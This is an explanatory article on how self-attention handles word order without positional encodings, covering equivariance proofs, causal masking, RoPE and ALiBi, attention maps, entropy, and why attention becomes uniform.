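# Self-attention without position information: why it loses word order and what attention maps show

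## How self-attention weighs tokens and where position enters

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, uses self-attention to combine information from different parts of its input. For each word of a sentence, the model computes how much to draw from every other word. This calculation uses the content of the words but not their order, so designers usually supply position as a separate signal. Researchers have used proofs, training runs and attention maps to find out what a model loses without that signal, and why some models do fairly well without it.

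Recurrent neural networks, the older standard for text, read one word after another, so word order was part of the computation. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped recurrence to gain speed, since a computer could then process all the words of a sentence at once. They also dropped convolution, which combines each word with its neighbours. This left the model with no built-in information about position, so they added it separately.

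### From tokens to attention weights

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is usually a piece of a word. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, give the example "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", which has 7 tokens if each word is a token and 36 if each character is. Splitting text into word pieces usually gives a number in between. Outside text, a token can be an item a shopper clicked or a patch of an image.

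The model first looks up each token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a list of numbers learned during training (512 numbers in the original transformer). It depends only on the token, so "dog" gets the same embedding at the start of a sentence as at the end.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, six in the original encoder and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer updates every token's vector, called its hidden state. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that a layer adds its output to the existing hidden state. Information that enters early, including position, stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it.

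Each layer contains several attention heads, which run side by side and do the same kind of computation with different learned matrices. A head multiplies each hidden state by three matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token $j$. The comparison is a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), which after scaling gives the attention score $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, positive numbers that sum to 1. The head's output $z_i$ is the average of the values under those weights:

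$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l}e^{s_{il}}},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divided each dot product by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a range where training makes very little progress.

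If the query of "bites" in some head scores 2 against "dog", 0 against itself and 1 against "man" in the sentence "dog bites man", exponentiating the scores gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the sentence is reversed to "man bites dog", each word keeps its weight in the first layer when there is no position signal, because "bites" has the same query and the three words have the same keys. The output for "bites" is therefore the same in both sentences. *Positional Information*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses this pair of sentences to introduce permutation equivariance, the property that reordering the inputs reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else.

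The rest of the layer adds no information about word order. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately with the same parameters. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers in a hidden state within a steady range, uses the mean and variance of each token's own vector. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) point out in *Train Short, Test Long* that the embedding lookup and the final prediction step also treat each vector separately. Tokens therefore interact only in attention. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no attention layers, which predicts from the current token alone, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which.

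### The causal mask

In the example above, "bites" could draw on the words to both sides of it. A model in which every token can draw on every other is bidirectional. BERT, which learns by filling in blanked-out words, is the best-known case. Models of the GPT type learn to predict the next token, and for them a view of later tokens would give away the answer. They use a causal mask: a token may attend (give weight) only to itself and to earlier tokens. The program sets every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight exactly zero, and the remaining weights still sum to 1. Phuong and Hutter call this the main architectural difference between BERT and GPT. (BERT's training task goes by the name "masked language modelling", but that mask hides words in the input and has nothing to do with the causal one.)

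The causal mask depends on token order. With the earlier scores of 2, 0 and 1, "bites" under a causal mask can attend to "dog" and itself in "dog bites man", with weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and to "man" and itself in "man bites dog", with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The outputs differ even though the embeddings and matrices are the same and there is no position encoding. The number of visible tokens also grows along the sequence, from one for the first token to all of them for the last. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts the mask as an implicit source of position information. A bidirectional model has no such source, so a finding about one kind of model need not hold for the other.

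### Where an explicit position signal can go

A position encoding is any explicit signal that gives the model information about a token's position. Designers have put it in the embeddings, the queries and keys, or the attention scores.

The original transformer adds a vector to each embedding before the first layer:

$$h_i = e(x_i) + p_i$$

Here $e(x_i)$ is the embedding of the token at position $i$, and $p_i$ depends only on $i$. In the sinusoidal version, the entries of $p_i$ come in pairs, $\sin(i\omega_m)$ and $\cos(i\omega_m)$, whose frequency $\omega_m = 10000^{-2m/d}$ falls from one pair to the next ($d$ is the length of the embedding). *Position Encoding in Transformers* (Li, 2026) compares the pairs to clocks that run at different speeds. With eight dimensions there are four clocks, and their hands turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token. The fast clocks distinguish neighbouring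 tokens, and the slow ones cover longer stretches of text. The other version, used in BERT and GPT-2, learns a separate vector for each position, so the model has no usable vector for positions beyond the longest text it trained on. Vaswani and colleagues tried both versions and got nearly identical results.

The model adds each token's content and position vectors together, so a first-layer attention score has four parts: content against content, content against position, position against content, and position against position. The score for a pair of tokens can therefore depend on where the pair sits in the text, even if the distance between them stays the same. In a test with random queries and keys in Dive into Deep Learning, moving every position along by 17 changed scores computed with sinusoidal position encodings by as much as 2.7, which is more than enough to reorder the attention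 weights.

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, left the embeddings alone and rotated the queries and keys. Their rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in the plane, and turns it by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}}=\frac{q_i^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

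Turning both vectors by the same extra angle leaves the angle between them unchanged, so the score depends on the two positions only through their difference, $j-i$. In the textbook's test, shifting the positions by 17 changed RoPE scores by about two millionths, which is rounding error.

Su and colleagues also list among RoPE's properties that the dependency between tokens decays with distance. Li is rightly more careful about this. If one pair of numbers rotates by 1 radian per token, and the query and key point the same way before the rotation, the score is proportional to the cosine of the distance, which is 1 at distance 0, −0.99 at distance 3 and 0.96 at distance 6. Many pairs rotating at different speeds may together produce a general decline, but a decline isn't guaranteed for a particular query, key or head. RoPE has still become the usual choice, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention*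 (2026) lists the LLaMA, PaLM, CodeGen and DeepSeek families among the models that use it.

The last option is to change the score directly. Press and colleagues did this with ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts a penalty that grows with distance:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m_h\,(i-j)$$

The slope $m_h$ is a fixed number for head $h$, and $i-j$ is how many tokens back token $j$ is from token $i$. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256. For a token ten places back, the head with the largest slope subtracts 5 from the score, which reduces that token's exponential in the softmax to under 1 per cent of its original value. The head with the smallest slope subtracts about 0.04, which leaves 96 per cent. T5, an earlier model, has a similar term, but training sets its value for each head and each range of distances.

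Where position information enters the model affects what researchers can later find inside it. An added position vector becomes part of the hidden states and therefore of the values. RoPE and ALiBi act in every layer but only on the attention scores, so the values carry no explicit position signal. Press and colleagues suspected that keeping position information out of the values helps a model handle texts longer than those it trained on. A model or layer with no position encoding is called NoPE, though a causal NoPE model still has its causal mask.

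### Reading an attention map

An attention map is the table of weights for one head and one input, which papers usually print as a heatmap. Row $i$ belongs to the token that the head is updating and column $j$ to the token it draws from, though some authors, Phuong and Hutter among them, swap the two. In a causal model every cell above the diagonal is zero. Here are three idealised causal maps for four tokens, with each cell listing one row of weights:

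| Row | Uniform | Diagonal | Previous token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |

A uniform head averages all visible tokens, and attention tends towards this pattern without position information. A diagonal head attends only to the current token. A previous-token head attends to the token before it, which appears on the attention map as a stripe one cell below the diagonal. Gelberg and colleagues treat the diagonal and previous-token patterns as common in language models.

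The first row is the same in all three maps and carries no information about the head, because the first token can attend only to itself. In the uniform map, every row is even, but the mask makes the first column add up to 2.08 and the last to 0.25, so the early tokens look favoured on a heatmap.

A bright cell next to the diagonal of an attention map doesn't necessarily come from position. If "Obama" puts its weight on "Barack" because the two words go together, the bright cell is the same one that a head attending to the previous token would produce. Averaging the maps over many texts, position by position, helps distinguish the two cases, because content matches fall in different places and blur, while a preference for a position stays in the same place. But averaging also loses information. If the last of four tokens puts all its weight on token 1 in one text, token 2 in a second, token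 3 in a third and token 4 in a fourth, its averaged row is 1/4 everywhere, the same as for a head that always spreads its weight evenly.

A large weight also doesn't prove that the model benefits from the tokens that receive it. Dive into Deep Learning describes a small two-layer ALiBi model trained on 128-byte stretches of Wikipedia text and then run on 512-byte stretches. For bytes past the first 128, the head whose distance penalty had the gentlest slope put about 40 per cent of its weight on material at least 128 bytes back. The distance penalty alone, without content scores, produces almost the same figure. Blocking all of that distant material left the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) unchanged at 9.9.

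### Attention entropy

Judging by eye how even a row is works for four tokens and fails for four thousand. The usual measure is attention entropy. It applies Shannon's entropy, for which Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, gives the standard definition, to one row of weights:

$$H_i=-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$$

A weight of zero adds nothing to the entropy. For a uniform row of four, the entropy is $-4\times\tfrac14\ln\tfrac14=\ln 4$, or about 1.39 (2 bits with base-2 logarithms). For a peaked row of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 it is about 0.17, and for a row with all its weight on one token it is 0. A row of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 looks clearly peaked on a heatmap, but its entropy is 0.94, about two thirds of the maximum.

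Entropy measures how concentrated a row's weight is and doesn't depend on which positions receive it. The diagonal and previous-token maps above both have an entropy of 0 in every row, and so would the map of a head that put all of each row's weight on one token based only on content.

The maximum entropy for $n$ visible tokens is $\ln n$, so under a causal mask it grows from row to row. It is 0 for the first token, 0.69 for the second and 1.39 for the fourth. Comparing the entropies of early and late rows therefore partly measures how many tokens each row can attend to. Dividing each entropy by its maximum corrects for this, except in the first row, where the maximum is 0. It also matters whether entropy is computed before or after averaging across texts. In the example of the four texts, each row has an entropy of 0, but the averaged row has the maximum of 1.39. Averaging first would therefore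 make the attention look uniform, even though it was as sharp as possible in each text.

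## What the proofs show about attention without position information

In a bidirectional model with no position encoding, reordering the input doesn't change any token's output in any layer. For example, "bites" has the same output in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". The proof takes a few lines of matrix algebra and also shows which changes to the model would mean the result no longer holds.

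### The proof of permutation equivariance

If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the hidden states of the $n$ tokens, reordering the tokens means multiplying $X$ by a permutation matrix $P$, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by the transpose undoes the reordering, so $P^\top P = I$. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (Candogan, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for models that process image patches, but the same proof works for any tokens.

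Each token's query, key and value depend only on that token's own row, so they move with it:

$$(PX)W_Q = PQ,\qquad (PX)W_K = PK,\qquad (PX)W_V = PV$$

The scores compare every query with every key. Reordering both puts the same numbers into different cells of the score matrix $S$:

$$\frac{(PQ)(PK)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} = P\,\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,P^\top = PSP^\top$$

The softmax takes one row at a time and divides each exponential by the sum of the row. A row with the same numbers in a different order has the same sum, so each weight moves with its score. With $A$ for the original matrix of weights:

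$$\mathrm{softmax}(PSP^\top) = PAP^\top$$

Finally, the weights multiply the reordered values, and the two matrices in the middle cancel:

$$PAP^\top PV = PAV$$

The original output was $AV$, so the new output has the same rows in the new order. TorchLean's *Permutation Equivariance of Self-Attention (No Positional Encoding)* is a computer-checked version of this proof, written in the proof language Lean.

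The softmax step also shows that reordering the words moves the weights in the attention map without changing their values. If 80 per cent of the attention weight for "Obama" falls on "Barack" in one order, it does so in every order, and the cell showing that weight moves to the new row and column for the two words.

The result carries over to a whole network by induction. Reordering a sentence reorders the rows of embeddings that enter the first layer. Now suppose that some layer receives $PH$ in place of $H$. Each head's output moves by $P$, as above. Adding the output $Z$ to the hidden states keeps the order, because $PH + PZ = P(H+Z)$, and the feed-forward network and layer normalisation treat each row separately. The next layer therefore also receives its usual input in the new order. For a network $f$ of any depth,

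$$f(PX) = P f(X)$$

The algebra assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) point out in *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* that ordinary floating-point addition can lose small terms, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218. On real hardware, the two sides of the equation therefore agree only up to rounding.

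### "Dog bites man" in numbers

The smallest possible example has embeddings of one number each: 1 for "dog", 0 for "bites" and −1 for "man". Let the query, key and value maps all multiply by 1. "Dog" then scores 1 against itself, 0 against "bites" and −1 against "man". The softmax turns these scores into the weights in the top row of this table:

| Token | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "bites" | Weight on "man" | Output |
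|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.575 |
| bites | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| man | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | −0.575 |

No entry depends on a word's position, so the table is the same for "man bites dog". Listed in word order, the outputs are (0.575, 0, −0.575) for one sentence and (−0.575, 0, 0.575) for the other.

### Equivariance and invariance

Those two lists are different, so this attention layer is not permutation invariant. An invariant layer's whole output would stay the same under reordering. Invariance appears only when something combines the outputs into a single answer. For both sentences, the average of the three outputs is 0 and the maximum is 0.575. A classifier that reads one special token added to every input, as BERT's does, is also invariant, because reordering the other tokens doesn't change that token's output.

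*Graphical einops* (2026) separates two properties of attention. Attention is equivariant in its queries, meaning that reordering them reorders the outputs in the same way. It is invariant to reordering the keys and values together, because each output is a sum over them. Self-attention computes queries, keys and values from the same tokens, so reordering the tokens reorders the outputs without otherwise changing them.

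Papers often confuse invariance with equivariance. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, defines invariance as an unchanged output and then attributes it to unmasked self-attention, which the two lists above contradict. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, make the opposite mistake in one definition by calling an unchanged output "equivariant". *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) correctly proves equivariance but then calls self-attention a "set function". *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) gives the right formula but adds that the output depends only on the set of input tokens.

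Unlike an invariant layer, an equivariant layer can give each word its own label. For example, it can label "bank" as a riverside when "water" and "fishing" appear anywhere in the sentence.

### Tasks and languages out of reach

Suppose a bidirectional model without position encodings must predict the biter, and both sentences are equally common in its training data. It must give "dog" the same probability $p$ for both sentences. Its average loss is $-\tfrac12[\ln p + \ln(1-p)]$, which is lowest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the same as guessing between the two at random. More data, more layers or longer training can't lower this minimum, because the proof holds for every setting of the weights.

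Without position information, repeated tokens also get identical outputs. Swapping the two copies of "dog" in "dog bites dog" leaves the input unchanged, so by equivariance their outputs must be the same. For the same reason, the model has to make the same prediction for both blanks in a fill-in-the-blank exercise.

Most real tasks don't depend on word order alone. The words "man", "eats" and "apple", for example, are usually enough to tell who eats what. The proof therefore doesn't show how badly a model without position information does on ordinary text. When bidirectional models are trained without it, they do badly.

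Formal language theory describes more exactly what is lost. In this theory, a language is any set of strings, and a model recognises it by accepting those strings and rejecting all others. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (Lin and Barcelo, 2025) surveys what transformers can recognise when the output at an end-of-string symbol decides whether a string is accepted. In an unmasked model without position encodings, reordering the letters doesn't change that output, so a model that accepts a string must also accept all its reorderings. Such a model can check whether a string has more a's than b's, but not whether brackets match, because it has to treat "()" and ")(" alike.

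Lin and Barcelo report that a simplified kind of attention without position information, which averages the tokens with the highest score, recognises exactly the reorderable languages whose letter counts satisfy some system of polynomial inequalities. One example is the set of all strings in which the number of a's is at least the square of the number of b's. Ordinary softmax attention can recognise all of these languages too. The class is rich enough that no algorithm can decide, for every model of the simplified kind, whether it accepts any string at all.

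Position encodings can remove the restriction. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) cites a proof by Yun and colleagues that equivariant transformers become universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions once each position has a distinct encoding.

### What the causal mask changes

The proof treats all pairs of tokens alike, but a mask doesn't. If $M$ is the mask matrix, with a 1 where a token may attend and a 0 where it may not, the proof still works for any reordering $P$ that leaves the mask unchanged, meaning $PMP^\top = M$. No reordering leaves a causal mask unchanged, because token $i$ may attend to exactly $i$ tokens, so no two tokens may attend to the same number of tokens.

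Tsai and colleagues proved in 2019 that causally masked attention is not equivariant. They argue that if a query can't attend to some token, a reordering can move that token to where the query can attend to it. This generally changes the weighted average, though not if all the tokens are the same. With the mask, "dog" in the numerical example has an output of 1 in "dog bites man", where it can attend only to itself, and 0.575 in "man bites dog", where it can attend to all three words.

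Candogan and colleagues break the symmetry in a bidirectional model by multiplying each pair's score by a factor that shrinks with the distance $|i-j|$. One such factor is not quite enough for text, because reversing a sentence keeps the distance between every two words the same. "Man bites dog" is "dog bites man" reversed, so "dog" would still have the same output in both.

A single causal layer also misses some differences in word order. Irie compares the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c. In both, the last token is c and it can attend to a, b and c, so its query, keys and values are the same, and so is its output. By the same argument, a one-layer causal model predicts the same next word after "Alice paid Bob, so" as after "Bob paid Alice, so". The last output is the same only if the last token stays where it is. It is −0.575 for "dog bites man" and 0.575 for "man bites dog", so Irie goes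 too far in saying that it is the same under any permutation.

A second layer can tell the sequences apart. Let a, b and c have the embeddings 1, 0 and −1, and apply the same attention twice, leaving out the other parts of each layer to keep the arithmetic short:

| Sequence | Outputs of the first layer | Outputs of the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 0.5, −0.575 | 1, 0.781, 0.051 |
| b, a, c | 0, 0.731, −0.575 | 0, 0.461, −0.105 |

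After one layer, the output for c is the same in the sequences a, b, c and b, a, c, but the outputs for a and b differ. In a, b, c, the output for b is an average over a and b, while in b, a, c, b can attend only to itself. In the second layer, c attends to the first-layer outputs for a and b, so its own output differs too.

Matching brackets are a more useful case. Lin and Barcelo give a formula that needs only counts over the tokens so far. It requires that the string have equally many opening and closing brackets, and that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point. A causal layer with uniform attention can compare the two counts at every position and flag any position where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A later layer can then check for flags. This distinguishes ")(", which is flagged at its first token, from "()", which has the same totals but no flags.

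This construction needs numbers precise enough to keep count over text of any length. Nowak and colleagues studied causal models without position encodings whose precision stays fixed however long the input is. These models recognise only star-free languages, which are patterns built from letters by joining, combining and excluding, without a repetition operator. They can still represent order, because "every a comes before every b" is such a pattern. But they can't recognise "the number of a's is even", which is not star-free, however deep or wide they are.

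A model that can tell two orders apart may still be unable to compute a token's position. In *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths*, Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2026) consider a causal model that must output each token's position as a fraction of the total length. They prove that if position enters only through the attention scores, the worst-case error is at least 1/2, even if the model is given the total length. Suppose the input is the same token repeated $n$ times. All the values are equal, and any weighted average of equal values is that same value, so every position has the same hidden state in every layer. The model must then give the same output at every position, and the best constant output is near 1/2, which is wrong by about 1/2 at either end. The result also applies to RoPE and ALiBi, since both act only on the scores. Ordinary text isn't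 one repeated token, however, and trained causal models do find ways to estimate position.

### The 2026 necessity theorem

In *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers*, Cirrincione (2026) states as a theorem that a transformer with "no positional signal" can't solve any task that is sensitive to word order. The proof uses the same induction over layers to show that such a transformer is equivariant. Cirrincione concludes that this settles whether a transformer can do without position encodings.

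The theorem is sound for bidirectional models, including the BERT models in Cirrincione's experiments, but it doesn't state that the attention must be unmasked. Although "no positional signal" could be read as ruling out a causal mask, which Gelberg and colleagues count as an implicit source of position information, Cirrincione extends the result to any architecture whose scores depend on token embeddings alone. That includes GPT-type models without position encodings. For such a model, the induction fails at the first layer, and the a, b, c example contradicts the conclusion once there are two layers. Irie had described this mistake a year earlier.

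The printed formula also has an index error. It is correct for reorderings that undo themselves when repeated, such as swapping two words. But if a, b, c becomes b, c, a, the formula wrongly equates the output for c with the earlier output for a. Correcting the index fixes this. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025) handles the mask properly by limiting its equivariance proof to non-causal attention and stating that the property fails for causal heads.

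### Turing completeness without position encodings

A system is Turing complete if it can carry out any computation that a computer program can, given enough time and memory. Earlier proofs that transformers are Turing complete relied on position encodings. *Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (Li, Mao and Teng, 2026) proves Turing completeness without position encodings for a model that writes out intermediate tokens and attends only to a sliding window of recent tokens.

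The transformer has one layer and one head. The query and key matrices are zero, so every score is 0 and attention is exactly uniform over the window. The head can therefore measure only each symbol's share of the window. To turn shares into counts, the model keeps one marker symbol in the window. If the marker's share is 1/8 and the share of a is 3/8, the window holds three a's.

The order information comes from the movement of the window. Suppose the window holds a, b, b, so the count of a is odd and the count of b is even. When the oldest token drops out, both counts are even. Only the count of a has changed parity, so the lost token was an a. The model stores the old parities in a label on its newest token and can account for the tokens it has just added. It can therefore use the window as a queue, reading symbols off the front and adding new ones at the back. A machine with a queue and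 a finite set of rules, known as a Post machine, is Turing complete.

Li and colleagues stress that the model can't detect the order of tokens inside the window. Swapping two tokens in the middle doesn't change the next token, but it does change the output when they reach the front. The construction also needs a window that can grow during the computation, and numerical precision that grows with the logarithm of the window's length. This is how it avoids the limit that Nowak and colleagues proved for models with fixed precision. The construction is also slow. A computation of $t$ steps on $s$ memory cells takes on the order of $t \times s$ tokens, so a million steps on a thousand cells takes about a billion tokens.

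Li and colleagues set all the weights by hand, and their theorem doesn't imply that training would find them. The two-layer argument likewise shows only that some weights can separate the two sequences. Equivariance, however, holds for all weights, including any that training could reach.

This gap between what a transformer can express and what it learns is often wide. Lin and Barcelo give the example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of a's. A softmax transformer with position encodings can compute parity, but training one to do so accurately is extremely difficult. Recent work attributes this difficulty to the fact that changing any single letter changes the answer. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared the predictions of seven theories with the behavior of small transformers they trained and of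 large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, which tend to rest on hand-chosen weights. On parity, the small transformers failed to fit even their training data. Position encoding also strongly affected whether a model could handle inputs longer than those in training. Different tasks needed different encodings, and current theory doesn't explain why.

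## Why attention weights become uniform when position is removed

A model without position encodings can still attend sharply. In the "dog bites man" example, "dog" put 0.665 of its weight on itself. If the query map multiplies by 10 instead of 1, the scores for "dog" become 10, 0 and −10, and its weight on itself rises to 0.99995. The layer is still equivariant, because equivariance only requires the weights to move with the words and doesn't limit their size.

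Flat attention therefore must have some other cause, and there are at least five possibilities: the tokens may be identical, the initial scores may be similar, the task may depend on an order the model can't detect, the map may be an average over many inputs, or the input may be very long. Similar initial scores and long inputs also flatten attention in models with position encodings, so a flat map alone doesn't show that position information is missing.

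### Identical tokens

Gelberg and colleagues prove that a causal NoPE model has exactly uniform attention when every input token is the same, as in "aaaa". Every position has the same hidden state in every layer, as in Furuya and colleagues' example of a repeated token. All scores in a row are therefore equal, so token $i$ gives each of its $i$ visible tokens a weight of $1/i$. In a bidirectional model, the weights are $1/n$ for the same reason.

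The weights on such an input are $1/i$ whatever the query and key matrices contain, so training on it can't make them uneven. Changing those matrices has no effect on the loss, so the gradient of the loss with respect to them is zero.

RoPE makes the same map uneven. For example, if one pair of numbers turns by 1 radian per token, and the query and key are aligned before rotation with a score of 1 at distance 0, the fourth token's scores are −0.99, −0.42, 0.54 and 1, which give weights of 0.07, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.50. Gelberg and colleagues prove that every RoPE head, except degenerate ones whose scores are zero at every distance, has uneven weights on identical tokens if the text is long enough. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues prove in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2024) that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the RoPE weight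 largest at that distance. A RoPE head can therefore attend to the previous token even when all the keys are the same before rotation, which a NoPE head can't do because equal keys give equal scores.

For this input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the query and key matrices is still zero with RoPE. RoPE changes the attention weights, but they multiply equal values, so the head's output stays the same however uneven the weights are. Gelberg and colleagues mistakenly remark that the zero gradient of the loss doesn't carry over to RoPE. Their proof for RoPE concerns the gradient of the attention pattern, which is non-zero.

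Few inputs consist entirely of one repeated token, but many contain repeats, such as the blank patches in a scanned page. In "aaab", under a causal mask, the three a's have the same hidden state in every layer because each can attend only to a's. The b therefore gives the three a's equal weights, though it can give itself a different weight. This constraint doesn't apply to a sentence whose words are all different.

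### Scores that start close together

Nearly equal scores give nearly equal weights. If every score in a row of $n$ lies between $-d$ and $d$, each exponential lies between $e^{-d}$ and $e^{d}$, and their sum lies between $ne^{-d}$ and $ne^{d}$. Dividing the smallest exponential by the largest sum, and the largest by the smallest, gives

$$\frac{e^{-2d}}{n}\;\le\;\alpha_{ij}\;\le\;\frac{e^{2d}}{n}$$

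With $d=0.1$ and eight tokens, every weight lies between 0.102 and 0.153, close to the uniform 0.125. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version that replaces $2d$ with the gap between the largest and smallest score. The scores themselves can be far from zero, because adding 50 to all of them multiplies every exponential by the same factor and leaves the weights unchanged.

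Gelberg and colleagues use this idea to explain why NoPE models are slow to learn positional patterns such as the diagonal and previous-token heads. They measure how strongly a map of $T$ tokens follows a given pattern with a quantity they call positional bias:

$$A^c=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij},\qquad\text{where}\quad \sum_{j\le i}c_{ij}=0\ \text{ for every row } i$$

The numbers $c_{ij}$ describe the pattern. For a diagonal head, they are 1 on the diagonal and $-1/(i-1)$ in the other visible cells of row $i$, except that the first row has only one cell, so its number has to be 0. For the idealised four-token maps from the first section, this choice gives 0.75 for the diagonal map, 0 for the uniform map and −0.46 for the previous-token map.

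Uniform attention gives 0 for every pattern, but a value of 0 for one pattern doesn't prove that attention is uniform. For example, a third row of 2/3, 0 and 1/3 adds 0 to the diagonal measure, although its weights are far from equal. A match between two particular words can also raise the value in a single text, so Gelberg and colleagues define a positional head by its average value over many inputs.

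They then computed the gradient of $A^c$ in untrained RoPE and NoPE transformers for the diagonal and previous-token patterns. For both patterns, the gradient was larger with RoPE in every layer, and the gap grew in the deeper layers. For a small training step, the change in $A^c$ can't exceed the size of this gradient times the step size, so a small gradient limits how fast a positional pattern can develop. The gradient doesn't show whether the training data favour that pattern, because it is computed without the loss.

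### Does the similarity of embeddings explain the gap?

Gelberg and colleagues offer a theorem as the explanation. It concerns the prefix spread, the largest distance between a token's hidden state and the average of all the states up to that token or a later one. If the prefix spread is at most a small number $\varepsilon$ at the input to the first attention layer, then in every layer of a NoPE model the spread, the positional bias and the gradients of that bias are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. This holds with high probability over the random initial parameters, and the constants don't depend on the length of the text.

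The proof follows the states through one layer:

1. Similar hidden states have similar keys, so each score is close to the average of its row.
2. The softmax doesn't magnify the differences. If every score is within 0.1 of the row's average, the weights differ from uniform by at most 0.1 in total.
3. The head's output is therefore close to the plain average of the values, and averages of similar values are similar.
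4. The rest of the layer treats each token separately and can stretch the distances between tokens only by a limited factor, so the next layer also receives similar states.

Each layer can increase the spread by a limited factor, and these factors multiply with depth. In the proof, the constant in the bound on the spread is $(2A)^{L-1}$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $A$ bounds the growth in one layer. Even with $A=1$, the constant for a 24-layer model like the one trained in the paper is $2^{23}$, or about 8 million, so the guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is extremely small.

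A more serious problem is that the starting condition fails in the first layer for ordinary text. Gelberg and colleagues argue that embeddings are nearly alike at the start of training because their entries have a small variance. This is true of the embeddings, since vectors close to zero are close to each other. But the theorem concerns the states that enter attention, and the proof takes these to be normalised to length $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the number of entries. In their model $d$ is 896, so the length is about 30. Random vectors with that many entries are almost at right angles, so the states of two different words are about 42 apart. The theorem proves that similar states lead to flat attention and small gradients, but not that the states are similar.

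### Small initial weights flatten attention with or without RoPE

Untrained attention is nearly uniform anyway, because the query and key matrices start with small entries. Gelberg and colleagues list an initial range of 0.02 for their model. If this is the standard deviation of the entries of these matrices, each score has a standard deviation of $896\times0.02^2$, or about 0.36. In a row of 1,000 tokens, about two thirds of the weights would lie between roughly 0.0007 and 0.0013, even though the tokens are all different.

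Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, worked out when random attention is spread out or concentrated. They treat the tokens as independent random vectors in a bidirectional transformer and use a model from statistical physics. For very long sequences, they find a sharp threshold. If the tokens are normalised and unrelated, the threshold is a score standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which is 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. Below it, the weight spreads over more and more tokens as the sequence grows, while above it a few tokens picked out by chance keep a fixed share. For sequences of realistic length, the change is gradual and begins at about half the threshold, which is still far above the estimate of 0.36.

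RoPE doesn't change this starting point much. Barbero and colleagues prove that independent random queries and keys have an average RoPE score of 0 at every distance. Rotating a random vector of this kind leaves its distribution unchanged. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues from this symmetry that token $i$ gives each visible token a weight of about $1/i$ with or without RoPE, averaged over random initial parameters. Chowdhury also measured how strongly each input position affected the final hidden state in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model. The results with and without RoPE had a rank correlation of 0.99.

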